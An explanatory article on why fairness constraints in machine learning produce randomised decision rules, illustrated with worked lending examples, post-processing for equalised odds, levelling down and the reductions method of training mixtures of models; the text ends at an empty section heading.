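# Randomised Decision Rules in Fair Machine Learning: Why They Arise, the Case Against Deciding by Lottery, and the Alternatives

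## What a randomised classifier is and what fairness constraints ask for

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. In the simplest version, the rule turns what a bank, an employer or a court knows about a person into a yes or a no. Most classifiers are deterministic, meaning the same information always produces the same answer. A randomised classifier, also called a "stochastic classifier" in some papers, gives each person a probability of a yes and then draws the answer at random, so two applicants with identical files can receive different decisions.

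Randomised rules arise often in fair machine learning, the field that studies how automated decisions treat groups such as races or sexes and how to reduce differences in that treatment. Several standard methods produce them, as do newer ones. For example, the method in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) adjusts an existing classifier to meet a constraint such as fairness between groups, and produces a randomised rule.

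### A lending example

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. It cannot know in advance who will repay and who will default, so it uses a score, a number that ranks applicants by predicted outcome, and lends to those above a chosen cut-off, called the threshold.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly use a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans. At that score, about 82% of people did not default, where default meant falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. If lenders just break even at 620, a bad loan costs them 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a good borrower.

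The imaginary lender's score is much cruder, with only three values. The table shows how many applicants in each band would repay and how many would default.

| Score band | Group A: repay | Group A: default | Group B: repay | Group B: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 | 40 | 250 | 100 |
| Middle | 120 | 120 | 150 | 100 |
| Low | 60 | 240 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 500 | 500 |

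Two rates describe how well a cut-off works. The true positive rate is the share who get a loan among people who would repay. The false positive rate is the share who get one among people who would default. "Positive" here means repaying. Papers that predict default swap the labels, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that this often causes confusion.

| Who gets a loan | A: all applicants | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: all applicants | B: true positive rate | B: false positive rate |
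|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band only | 46% | 70% | 10% | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| High and middle | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal processing) plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for each cut-off. Group A's curve runs from (0%, 0%) through (10%, 70%) and (40%, 90%) to (100%, 100%). Group B's curve runs through (20%, 50%) and (40%, 80%), and lies below group A's. A lower curve means, as Hardt and colleagues stress, that the score predicts less well for that group. It does not mean that more people in the group default.

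### What the constraints require

Suppose the lender uses the same strict cut-off for everyone and lends only to the high band. Under the field's usual definitions, whether this is fair to group B depends on how rates compare between groups. In the notation used here, Ŷ = 1 means "gets a loan", Y = 1 means "would repay", G is the applicant's group, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

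Demographic parity requires every group to receive a yes at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender's strict cut-off fails demographic parity because it selects 46% of one group and 35% of the other. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The cut-off would also fail this looser rule, since 35/46 is about 76%.

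Equal opportunity makes the comparison only among people who would repay, and so requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here, a good borrower has a 70% chance of approval in group A but only 50% in group B. Some papers state the condition as equal false negative rates, which is equivalent because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.

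Equalised odds adds the people who would default. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 0 and y = 1

On the graph, equal opportunity puts the two groups at the same height, and equalised odds puts them at the same point.

The definitions can conflict. A lender with perfect foresight would lend to 60% of group A and 50% of group B, because those are the shares who repay. This satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues consider it a serious flaw that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor. They also object that a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still satisfy demographic parity, as long as it lent to the same percentage of each. Practical methods usually allow a small tolerance instead of requiring exact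 equality.

All of these conditions apply to groups rather than to particular applicants. Individual fairness, by contrast, requires that similar people be treated similarly.

### Two ways to write down a lottery

Say the lender now wants demographic parity and keeps the strict cut-off for group A, so that 46% of group A gets a loan. It then needs to make 460 loans to group B. The strict cut-off gives 350 and the looser one gives 600. There is no cut-off in between, though a score with more values might have offered one closer to 460. Starting from the strict cut-off, the lender needs 110 more borrowers from a middle band of 250 people who all have the same score. One solution is to give each of the 250 a 110/250, or 44%, chance of a loan.

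Such a rule is a randomised classifier, usually written as a function f that maps each applicant's information x to the probability of a yes. For group B, f(x) is 1 in the high band, 0.44 in the middle and 0 in the low band. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) use this definition in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* and note that deterministic classifiers are the special case where f(x) is always 0 or 1.

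The other way to write the rule is as a mixture of classifiers. The lender keeps a list of deterministic rules g₁, g₂, …, gₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that add up to one. To decide a case it draws one rule from the list and applies it. An applicant's chance of a yes is then the total probability of the rules that would accept them:

f(x) = p₁g₁(x) + p₂g₂(x) + … + pₙgₙ(x)

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, use this formula for what they call a stochastic ensemble. For group B, the list needs only two rules: the strict cut-off with probability 0.56 and the looser one with probability 0.44. Both rules accept the high band, so f(x) = 0.56 + 0.44 = 1. Only the looser one accepts the middle band, so f(x) = 0.44. Neither accepts the low band, so f(x) = 0 there, which gives the same f as before.

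In this case the mixture is a random threshold, which *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) defines as a probability distribution over cut-offs, with a fixed cut-off as the special case where one value has all the probability. The rules in a mixture can also be models that use different scores. If one relies mainly on income and another on payment history, the applicants with probabilities between 0 and 1 are those on whom the models disagree.

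The first form can also always be converted into the second. The lender draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose f(x) is at least u. Each value of u gives a deterministic rule, and an applicant with f(x) = 0.44 is approved for 44% of the values. The choice between a coin for each case and a draw among models is therefore partly a choice of description, but it matters a good deal once the lender decides how often to draw.

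The user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source Python library of fairness methods, includes an example that uses hospital records of diabetes patients to predict readmission with equal true positive rates for women and men. The fitted rule predicts readmission for every woman with a score above 0.110, and with probability 0.371 for women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the corresponding range is 0.099 to 0.104 and the probability is only 0.002, so the men's rule is very nearly deterministic.

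### Predictions, training and inconsistent people

The probability of a yes is a policy set by the lender, whereas a predicted probability is a forecast of whether the applicant will repay. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1 that a computer attaches to a person. In group B's high band, 250 of 350 people repay, about 71%, and the lender gives all 350 a loan. In its middle band, 60% repay, and the lender gives each applicant a 44% chance of a loan. *Classification* cautions against reading even a forecast score as an individual's probability. A well-calibrated score of 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score repay, but it doesn't identify which of them will.

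If accuracy were all that mattered, it would also make no sense to use a person's forecast probability of repaying as their chance of getting a loan. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 for each of 100 people, and 70 of them will repay. Lending to all 100 is the right decision in 70 cases, while lending to each with probability 0.7 is right in 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cases on average.

Chance also enters when engineers train a model. Many training programs start from random settings, fixed by a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a somewhat different model. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) varies only the seed in its experiments and produces several models with comparable accuracy that may disagree about some people, which is called predictive multiplicity. Once trained, each of these models can still be deterministic, giving the same answer every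 time for the same applicant's file.

A randomised classifier differs from an inconsistent human decision-maker because its odds are part of the design. Two loan officers may read the same file differently, or one officer may be more generous on Friday than on Monday. Nobody chose those odds or can look them up, and they may depend on things that should play no part, such as an applicant's accent. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide, for example, states that users have explicit access to the probability distribution behind each method's random predictions. With that access, a lender can calculate in advance how the lottery will affect each group's average rate, which it cannot do for a loan officer's inconsistency.

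### How often to draw

The function f does not specify when the draw takes place. The lender could make a new draw for every decision. Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient method does this by storing a list of weighted models and picking one at random for each data point. According to its documentation, repeated calls on the same data may give different answers by design. A programmer can fix the random seed to make a run reproducible, which is useful for testing, but the applicants in that run still face a lottery.

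The lender could instead make one draw for each person and keep it, most simply by writing the result down. Cotter and colleagues analyse a version that needs no record. It uses a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input into a random-looking number, to turn the applicant's information into the draw. The same file then always produces the same number and the same answer, so two people with identical files share a draw.

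Or it could draw once for the whole population, picking one rule from the mixture at the start and applying it to everybody. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies procedures of this general kind, which replace a randomised classifier with a deterministic one sampled from it. In the lending example, there is then a 44% chance that everyone in the middle band of group B gets a loan and a 56% chance that no one in it does.

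An applicant in the middle band has a 44% chance before the draw under any of these arrangements, but the outcomes for the group can differ greatly.

### Parity on average and parity in the decisions

Fairness constraints on a randomised classifier normally apply to averages over the draw. Agarwal and colleagues make this explicit for mixtures, where the error rate and the group rates in the constraint are both weighted averages of the models' rates. For group B the calculation is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 60% = 46%, which equals group A's rate. Here, expected parity means equality of these average group rates, and realised parity means equality of the group rates in the decisions the lender actually issues.

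With a separate draw for each of the 250 people in the middle band, the realised rate stays close to the expected rate. The number of extra loans averages 110 with a standard deviation of about 8, so group B's overall rate is between 44.4% and 47.6% in roughly 95 rounds out of 100. At a small branch with 40 applicants from group B, ten of them in the middle band, the standard deviation of the rate is about 4 percentage points, and visible gaps will be common. With a single draw for the whole population, the realised rate is either 35% or 60%, never 46%, although expected parity holds exactly.

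Research on fair allocation uses a similar pair of terms. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021), which randomises the order of people in a ranking, distinguishes "ex-ante" fairness, a property of the procedure that selects the outcome, from "ex-post" fairness, which depends only on the final outcome.

Expected parity also holds only for the rate that the lender chose to equalise. Under the 44% lottery, the true positive rate is 63.2% for group B and 70% for group A, while the false positive rate is 28.8% for group B and 10% for group A. The lottery therefore satisfies demographic parity but neither of the other two conditions.

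Researchers and practitioners disagree about randomised predictions. According to Fairlearn's guide, many definitions of fairness require them. Cotter and colleagues report that some practitioners may object to them on ethical grounds, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) offers a deterministic substitute for settings that need one, even if it is somewhat less accurate or slightly violates the fairness constraint. Why do methods meant to make decisions fairer end up making them at random, and is it acceptable to decide about people that way?

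## How equalising error rates leads to a coin flip

A lender that already has a classifier can try to make it fair without rebuilding it, by changing some of its outputs, which is called post-processing. The best-known version comes from Hardt and colleagues, who published it with their definitions of equalised odds and equal opportunity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates, often as a first step before other goals. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it shows why the method leads to a coin flip.

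### What a correction can reach

Hardt and colleagues let the corrected rule use only the old prediction and the applicant's group, and call such a rule a derived predictor. The rule may involve chance, but applicants with the same group and old prediction have the same probability of each outcome, whatever else is in their files. A lender can therefore correct a model it has bought without knowing how the model works.

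With two groups and yes-or-no predictions there are only four kinds of applicant, so four probabilities describe the whole rule. Write p for the chance that a predicted yes stays a yes and q for the chance that a predicted no becomes a yes, with a subscript for the group. If a group's old false and true positive rates are F and T, its new rates are:

new false positive rate = F × p + (1 − F) × q

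new true positive rate = T × p + (1 − T) × q

For example, among people who would default, the model predicted yes for a share F, and a fraction p of them keep that yes. It predicted no for the rest, and a fraction q of them now get a loan.

If p and q can only be 0 or 1, the lender has four options in each group. It can keep every prediction, reverse every prediction, refuse everyone or approve everyone, and each option is a point on the ROC graph. Probabilities in between give weighted averages of these points, so the reachable error rates fill the convex four-sided region with these points as its corners. No rule derived from the old prediction can achieve error rates outside this region.

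Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender needs a point that lies in both regions. One always exists, because every region contains the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the lender ignores the predictions and approves everyone with the same probability. The lender's aim is to find a shared point that is better than those on the diagonal.

### A worked example

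Suppose the old predictions have a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in group 0, and rates of 0.2 and 0.6 in group 1. The groups are the same size, half of each would repay, and the lender minds both kinds of error equally. Without a coin, these are its options:

| Rule | Group 0 (false, true positive rate) | Group 1 (false, true positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every prediction | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.6) |
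| Reverse every prediction | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Refuse everyone | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Approve everyone | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The two columns share only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a deterministic correction could equalise the odds only by ignoring the model's predictions.

With a coin, the lender can choose any values between 0 and 1 for the four probabilities, as long as they satisfy two equations:

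0.1p₀ + 0.9q₀ = 0.2p₁ + 0.8q₁ (equal false positive rates)

0.8p₀ + 0.2q₀ = 0.6p₁ + 0.4q₁ (equal true positive rates)

Among the values that equalise the error rates, the lender wants those with the lowest expected loss. The loss, like the error rates, is a weighted sum of the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. As Hardt and colleagues point out, the coefficients depend only on how often each combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs, so the lender needs eight aggregate shares and no individual files.

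In this case a sketch of the two regions is enough. Group 1's region lies entirely inside group 0's, so every point that group 1 can reach is available to both. The best of them is group 1's own starting point, (0.2, 0.6), where 30% of decisions are wrong. Refusing or approving everyone would get 50% wrong. Group 1 therefore keeps its predictions, with p₁ = 1 and q₁ = 0, and group 0 has to move to the same point:

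0.1p₀ + 0.9q₀ = 0.2

0.8p₀ + 0.2q₀ = 0.6

Multiplying the upper equation by 8 and subtracting the lower one leaves 7q₀ = 1, so q₀ = 1/7 and p₀ = 5/7. In group 0, the lender keeps a predicted yes with probability 5/7 and changes a predicted no to a yes with probability 1/7. For 1,000 people in group 0, the average result is as follows.

| Group 0 applicants | People | Loans after correction | Decisions reversed |
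|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, predicted yes | 400 | 285.7 | 114.3 |
| Would repay, predicted no | 100 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Would default, predicted yes | 50 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Would default, predicted no | 450 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 207.1 |

Now 300 of the 500 people who would repay get a loan (60%), as do 100 of the 500 who would default (20%). On average over the draws, equalised odds holds exactly.

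Getting there means reversing about 207 decisions at random. About 179 correct decisions become wrong, and 29 wrong ones become correct. Errors rise from 150 to 300, so group 0's error rate doubles from 15% to 30%.

Equivalently, for each applicant in group 0, the lender follows the model with probability 4/7, approves regardless with probability 1/7 and refuses regardless with probability 2/7. For three in seven of these applicants, nothing in the file affects the decision. An accuracy figure doesn't show how many people are affected in this way. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports an "intervention rate" for each method it compares, alongside accuracy and the gaps between groups.

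### From predictions to scores

A yes-or-no prediction discards a lot of information, so in the example, someone who just missed approval and someone with no realistic prospect of repaying have the same 1/7 chance of being approved. If the lender has the underlying score, it can do better by choosing a threshold for each group.

Each threshold for a group gives a point on that group's ROC curve. Equalised odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so separate thresholds can achieve it only where the curves meet. All curves meet at the two ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone, but they may not meet anywhere else. If they do, that point may give a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error.

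A random threshold gets around this. The lender picks a strict and a loose threshold for the group and draws between them at random for each applicant. The resulting rates lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve. By varying the thresholds and the odds, the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. Hardt and colleagues show that two thresholds are always enough, because the graph has only two dimensions. The points available to every group are those below all the curves, and the best one lies on the upper edge of that area. At that point, the group with the lowest curve can usually use a fixed threshold, but any group whose curve passes above the point needs a random one.

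The lender with three score bands from the previous section shows who ends up in the lottery. Group B's looser cut-off, which accepts the high and middle bands, has a false positive rate of 40% and a true positive rate of 80%. If both kinds of error cost the same, this is the best point the groups can share. Group A's curve passes above it. To bring group A down, the lender applies the strict cut-off with probability 2/3 and approves everyone with probability 1/3:

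false positive rate = 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 100% = 40%

true positive rate = 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 100% = 80%

Everyone in group A's high band gets a loan. The 240 people in its middle band and the 300 in its low band each have a one-in-three chance, even though half of the middle band would repay and only a fifth of the low band would. Group A's error rate rises from 22% to 28%, and group B's stays at 30%.

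In general, people above both thresholds always get a yes, people below both always get a no, and everyone in between gets a coin flip. More than one such band is possible, and in their study of American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues choose the one that contains the fewest people. The band has to be wide enough to make the group's decisions less accurate by the required amount. If decisions are much more accurate for one group than another, the band can therefore include people whom the score ranks quite clearly, as well as borderline cases.

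In the credit data, the scores are most accurate for white applicants, who are also the largest group. Equalised odds limits every group to the accuracy of the group that the scores predict worst. Hardt and colleagues estimate that a lender under this constraint would earn 80.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 99.3% for a single threshold, 92.8% under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity. Lending also becomes more cautious, and in all four groups studied, people who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

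### When thresholds are enough

Equal opportunity is cheaper for the lender partly because it drops one of the two equations. The groups only need the same true positive rate, which is the height on the graph. If a group's ROC curve is continuous, some threshold reaches any height the lender chooses between 0 and 1. Each group can then have one fixed threshold, and no applicant's outcome depends on a coin flip.

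The score has only three bands, so the lender has the same problem as with demographic parity. Group B reaches 80% with its looser cut-off, but group A's cut-offs jump from 70% to 90%, so the lender would have to draw lots for half of group A's middle band to match it.

A decision rule can also satisfy equalised odds without a coin flip if the groups' ROC curves coincide, even when they reach each point at different thresholds. Hardt and colleagues call these "matching" curves. In one of their examples, a score adds together a feature that predicts the outcome equally well in both groups, such as an applicant's financial activity, and a proxy for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. The proxy shifts every score in a group by the same amount, which leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, so the lender can undo the shift by moving one group's threshold by the same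 distance. Matching curves don't show that the original score was fair. In this example it was biased, but a fixed rule can correct the bias.

Accepting a small difference between groups may also avoid the need for random decisions. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, extend the linear program to allow a chosen gap in each error rate. In their illustration, strict equality requires randomisation, but a tolerance of 0.05 lets every group return to its own curve, where decisions need no randomisation. The tolerance needed depends on how far apart the groups are. In the worked example with yes-or-no predictions, the lender would have to accept a gap of 0.2, which means leaving the original predictions unchanged.

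### Making one group worse off

In that example, the correction leaves the decisions about group 1 unchanged and only doubles the number of mistakes the lender makes about group 0. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object to making the better-off group worse off when this only closes the gap and isn't needed to improve anything for the other group.

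They illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients as high risk, but this leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the developers decide that flagging more patients would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. They can still close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low risk, but this leaves more cancers undetected without helping any Black patient.

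Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to what the constraints leave unspecified. Equal opportunity doesn't set how high the shared true positive rate should be, so a method that maximises accuracy picks whichever level gives the fewest errors. In the worked example, the lender could raise group 1's true positive rate to 80% by approving half of its predicted noes, or lower group 0's to 60% by refusing a quarter of its predicted yeses. The average error rate would be 27.5% in the first case and 26.9% in the second, so an optimiser would level down for an improvement of 0.6 of a percentage point. Raising group 1's rate would, however, also triple that group's false positive rate from 20% to 60%.

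Depending on what each error costs, equalising error rates can even lead a lender to refuse everyone. If a bad loan costs 4.6 times as much as turning away a good borrower, as in the credit-score study, lending on the original predictions makes money in group 0 and loses money in group 1. The cheapest way to satisfy equalised odds is then to make no loans. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw a legal parallel with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to integrate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971.

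It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and from IBM's AI Fairness 360, another open-source toolkit. In the cases they report, the gap shrank because one group's rate rose and the other's fell. They acknowledge that these results don't settle whether the fall was avoidable, and they criticise the usual practice of reporting only the gap because it hides the fall. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead, so that a method must raise any rate below the minimum and there is no reason to lower the others.

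Hardt and colleagues had already defended the loss of accuracy as an incentive to improve predictions. Under equalised odds the corrected rule is only as good as the model's performance on the worst-predicted group, so a lender that wants to make more money has to predict better for that group. Suppose it improves group 1's rates from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.15, 0.7). The error rate falls from 30% to 22.5% in both groups, and the number of decisions reversed by chance in group 0 halves to about 104. Improving predictions for group 0 alone would not reduce the error rate in either group. The incentive is not much weaker when the worst-predicted group is small, whereas a lender that only maximises profit may not bother to improve its predictions for a small group. Hardt and colleagues argue that this moves the burden of uncertainty from applicants to the lender, which is the one able to collect better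 data.

This is a good argument about the lender's motives, but it leaves out some of the people harmed. In the example, about 114 people in group 0 who would have repaid lose their loans, and they can't improve the model any more than group 1 can. Hardt and colleagues also advise using the correction only once better features and more data are no longer an option. If a lender follows that advice, the incentive can achieve little, at least in the short run.

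Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a narrower version of the argument, in which developers might temporarily lower a model's performance for the advantaged group to stop a company from deploying it before it works acceptably for everyone. They stress that this needs a deliberate plan, because levelling down does not by itself improve the model for the disadvantaged group. They consider it a poor fit for cancer screening, where detecting one patient's tumour takes nothing away from another.

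### How far the correction can fall short

Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting the best possible score gives the best rule that satisfies equalised odds, so a lender with that score can't do better by training a fair model from the start. The best possible score is the true probability of repayment given everything in the file and the applicant's group. For an imperfect score, let d be its largest difference from the best possible score in the share of people above any threshold, within any combination of group and outcome. If the loss for a single decision is at most 1, the corrected rule's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d, or about 2.8d, above that of the best fair rule.

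The guarantee fails if the lender starts from yes-or-no predictions. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, construct a case in which half of all people would repay. In a version with convenient numbers, group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 95% of people, and a second feature does so for 90% of people in each group. A model trained only for accuracy uses only group membership, so it approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other.

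This model's predictions depend only on the group, so any correction that equalises the error rates must put both groups at the same point on the diagonal, and half of all decisions will be wrong. A rule that used the weaker clue would satisfy equalised odds exactly and be wrong only 10% of the time. By making both clues more reliable, Woodworth and colleagues can bring the best fair rule's error rate as close to zero as they like, while the corrected rule's stays at 50%.

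Having a score doesn't always help. In a variant where the model is limited to one input, it again uses group membership, and the correction again produces a rule no better than chance.

Such cases may be rare in practice. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, five from a US census survey and one on medical spending, using both ordinary methods and methods designed for fairness. They took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted it to equalise error rates to different degrees. At every degree, it matched or beat all the other models within the margin of error. Cruz and Hardt suggest that common methods already produce close to the best possible scores on tables of this kind. They did not test images or text, and a lender that receives only yes-or-no answers from a supplier can't rely on their result.

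Woodworth and colleagues propose doing both. The lender uses half of its data to train a model under an approximate fairness constraint and the other half to correct the remaining differences in error rates. They prove that if the trained model's error rates differ between groups by at most α, the correction adds at most α to its overall error rate. The correction may still involve coin flips, but a nearly fair model needs much less correction. The hard part is now the training step, which they show is computationally intractable to solve exactly for almost any interesting class of models.

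## How training under fairness constraints produces a mixture of models

Training a fair classifier is hard partly because its answers are yes or no. Suppose the lender slightly raises the weight a model gives to income. Usually no applicant crosses the line between refusal and approval, so the error rate and the group rates stay exactly the same. When an applicant does cross it, the rates jump. Many training programs improve a model in small steps by following the slope of its error, but here the slope is almost always zero.

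The set of fair models may also be non-convex, which makes optimisation harder. In a non-convex set, something between two members can fall outside the set. For example, two models may each approve 46% of both groups, while a model with settings halfway between theirs approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other.

A mixture's error rate and group rates are weighted averages of its models' rates, so they are linear in the weights. Mixtures therefore solve the problem of shape, because any blend of two fair mixtures is also fair. Finding the most accurate fair mixture is a linear program, like the correction in the previous section, but with an unknown weight for every model the lender could train.

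### A case with three models

Suppose the lender wants demographic parity and can train only three models.

| Rule | Error rate | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 18% | 10 points in favour of group A |
| Model 2 | 20% | 10 points in favour of group B |
| Model 3 | 30% | None |
| Even mixture of Models 1 and 2 | 19% | None on average |

A lender that wants a single model with no gap has to use Model 3, which gets 30% of decisions wrong. If it instead tosses a fair coin between Model 1 and Model 2 for each applicant, the expected gap is also zero and only 19% of decisions are wrong. If the lender tolerates a gap of 5 points, Model 3 is still the only single model that qualifies, but a mixture that uses Model 1 with probability 3/4 and Model 2 otherwise has an error rate of 18.5%.

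The coin flip affects only applicants on whom Models 1 and 2 disagree. If the groups are the same size, these applicants make up at least 10% of the total, because disagreement on fewer people could not change the gap by 20 points. They make up at most 38%, because exactly one of the two models is wrong about each of them.

### Putting a price on the gap

A standard way to handle a constraint is to replace it with a price, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Let λ be the charge, in percentage points of error, for each point by which approval rates favour group A. A gap in favour of group B earns a refund at the same rate. The models' total costs are:

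Model 1: 18 + 10λ

Model 2: 20 − 10λ

Model 3: 30

Model 1 has the lowest total when the fairness penalty is below 0.1, and Model 2 does when it is above. At 0.1 they tie at 19. Model 3, the only fair model, never has the lowest total, so the lender won't choose it at any penalty.

Developers often add a fixed penalty for unfairness to the training objective, which amounts to choosing λ in advance. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends adjusting λ during training instead, raising it while the model violates the constraint and lowering it when the model satisfies it with room to spare. The developer then does not have to guess λ, but in the three-model case, adjusting λ still selects only Model 1 or Model 2.

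Whatever the penalty on unfairness, the lowest loss plus penalty that a model can achieve is at most 19, while the best fair single model has a loss of 30. The 11-point difference is the duality gap. It disappears once the lender can mix models, because the even mixture is fair and has a loss of 19.

### The reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues turn these prices into a training method, which reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary weighted training tasks. For a mixture Q and a price λₖ on each constraint k, the total cost is the Lagrangian:

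L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (γₖ(Q) − cₖ)

Here γₖ(Q) is the mixture's gap on constraint k and cₖ is the tolerance. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It doesn't cover calibration, because calibration compares outcomes among people who received the same prediction, and that set of people changes with the model.

The method treats the problem as a game. A learner chooses the mixture to make L small, and a price-setter chooses the prices to make L large, with a cap B on their sum. Since L is linear in both the mixture and the prices, the game has an equilibrium, at which neither player gains by changing its choice. To approach it, the algorithm repeats four steps:

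1. The price-setter keeps a running score θₖ for each constraint, starting at zero, and sets λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
2. The learner trains the single model with the lowest total cost at these prices.
3. The price-setter adds η × (γₖ − cₖ) to each score, where γₖ is the new model's gap and η is a step size.
4. The algorithm averages all the models and all the prices so far, and stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average.

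This way of setting the penalty weights is the exponentiated-gradient update. If the models keep violating a constraint, its share of the budget B grows quickly. The 1 in the denominator allows the weights to sum to less than B when the models meet every constraint.

The learner's step is cost-sensitive classification, in which a mistake counts more for some people than for others. If the two groups are the same size, a penalty of 0.1 on the gap adds 0.2 to the loss for every approval in group A and subtracts 0.2 from the loss for every approval in group B.

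| Applicant | Cost of a no | Cost of a yes | Cheaper answer | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 1 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Group A, would default | 0 | 1.2 | No | 1.2 |
| Group B, would repay | 1 | −0.2 | Yes | 1.2 |
| Group B, would default | 0 | 0.8 | No | 0.8 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs. Any training program that accepts weighted examples can do this step, even if it has no fairness features. If the surcharge rises above 1, refusal becomes the lower-cost answer for people in group A who would repay, and the program is trained to refuse them. The lender needs to know each person's group only during training, whereas with post-processing it also needs to know the group for every decision.

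The three-model case has two constraints, one against a gap in favour of each group. With B = 1, η = 1 and no tolerance, their multipliers start out equal and cancel, so the learner picks Model 1. Model 1's gap raises the net multiplier to 0.067, which is still below the switching point of 0.1, so the learner picks Model 1 again. The net multiplier rises to 0.132 and the learner switches to Model 2, which brings it back to 0.067. From then on the two models alternate. After 100 rounds, the learner has picked Model 1 in 51 rounds and Model 2 in 49, and the average of these picks has an error rate of 18.98% and a gap of 0.2 percentage points.

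### How strong the guarantee is

With a suitable step size, the algorithm stops after at most 4ρ²B² log(|K| + 1)/ν² rounds, where |K| is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest amount by which any model can miss one of them. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the mixture's performance on new applicants. With high probability, two statements hold:

- The error rate exceeds that of the best fair mixture by at most 2ν, plus a sampling term.
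- Each gap exceeds its tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, plus a sampling term that depends on how much data there is about the people in that constraint.

For most kinds of model, the sampling terms shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so a group with a quarter as many examples has a term about twice as large.

These are worst-case bounds, and they can be very loose. For demographic parity between two groups, with B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the limit is about 26 million rounds, and each round trains a model. Even then, the fairness bound allows a gap 10.2 percentage points above the tolerance, not counting sampling error. A larger B tightens the fairness bound but raises the limit on rounds. The algorithm can stop much sooner, because it checks in every round whether either player could still gain.

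The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the method performs. Agarwal and colleagues used four datasets, training on 75% of each and testing on the rest.

| Dataset | Examples | What the model predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or gender and race together |
| COMPAS (US criminal justice) | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
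| US law students | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

Within statistical uncertainty, the mixtures matched or beat post-processing and, for demographic parity, two methods that reweight or relabel the training data. Almost every method greatly reduced the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose noticeably on the Dutch data. Post-processing left no detectable gap but sometimes made more errors than a mixture with a similarly small gap.

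Post-processing did better in Cruz and Hardt's later comparison, perhaps partly because they started from the most accurate of thousands of models.

### Why the average is fair when the last model is not

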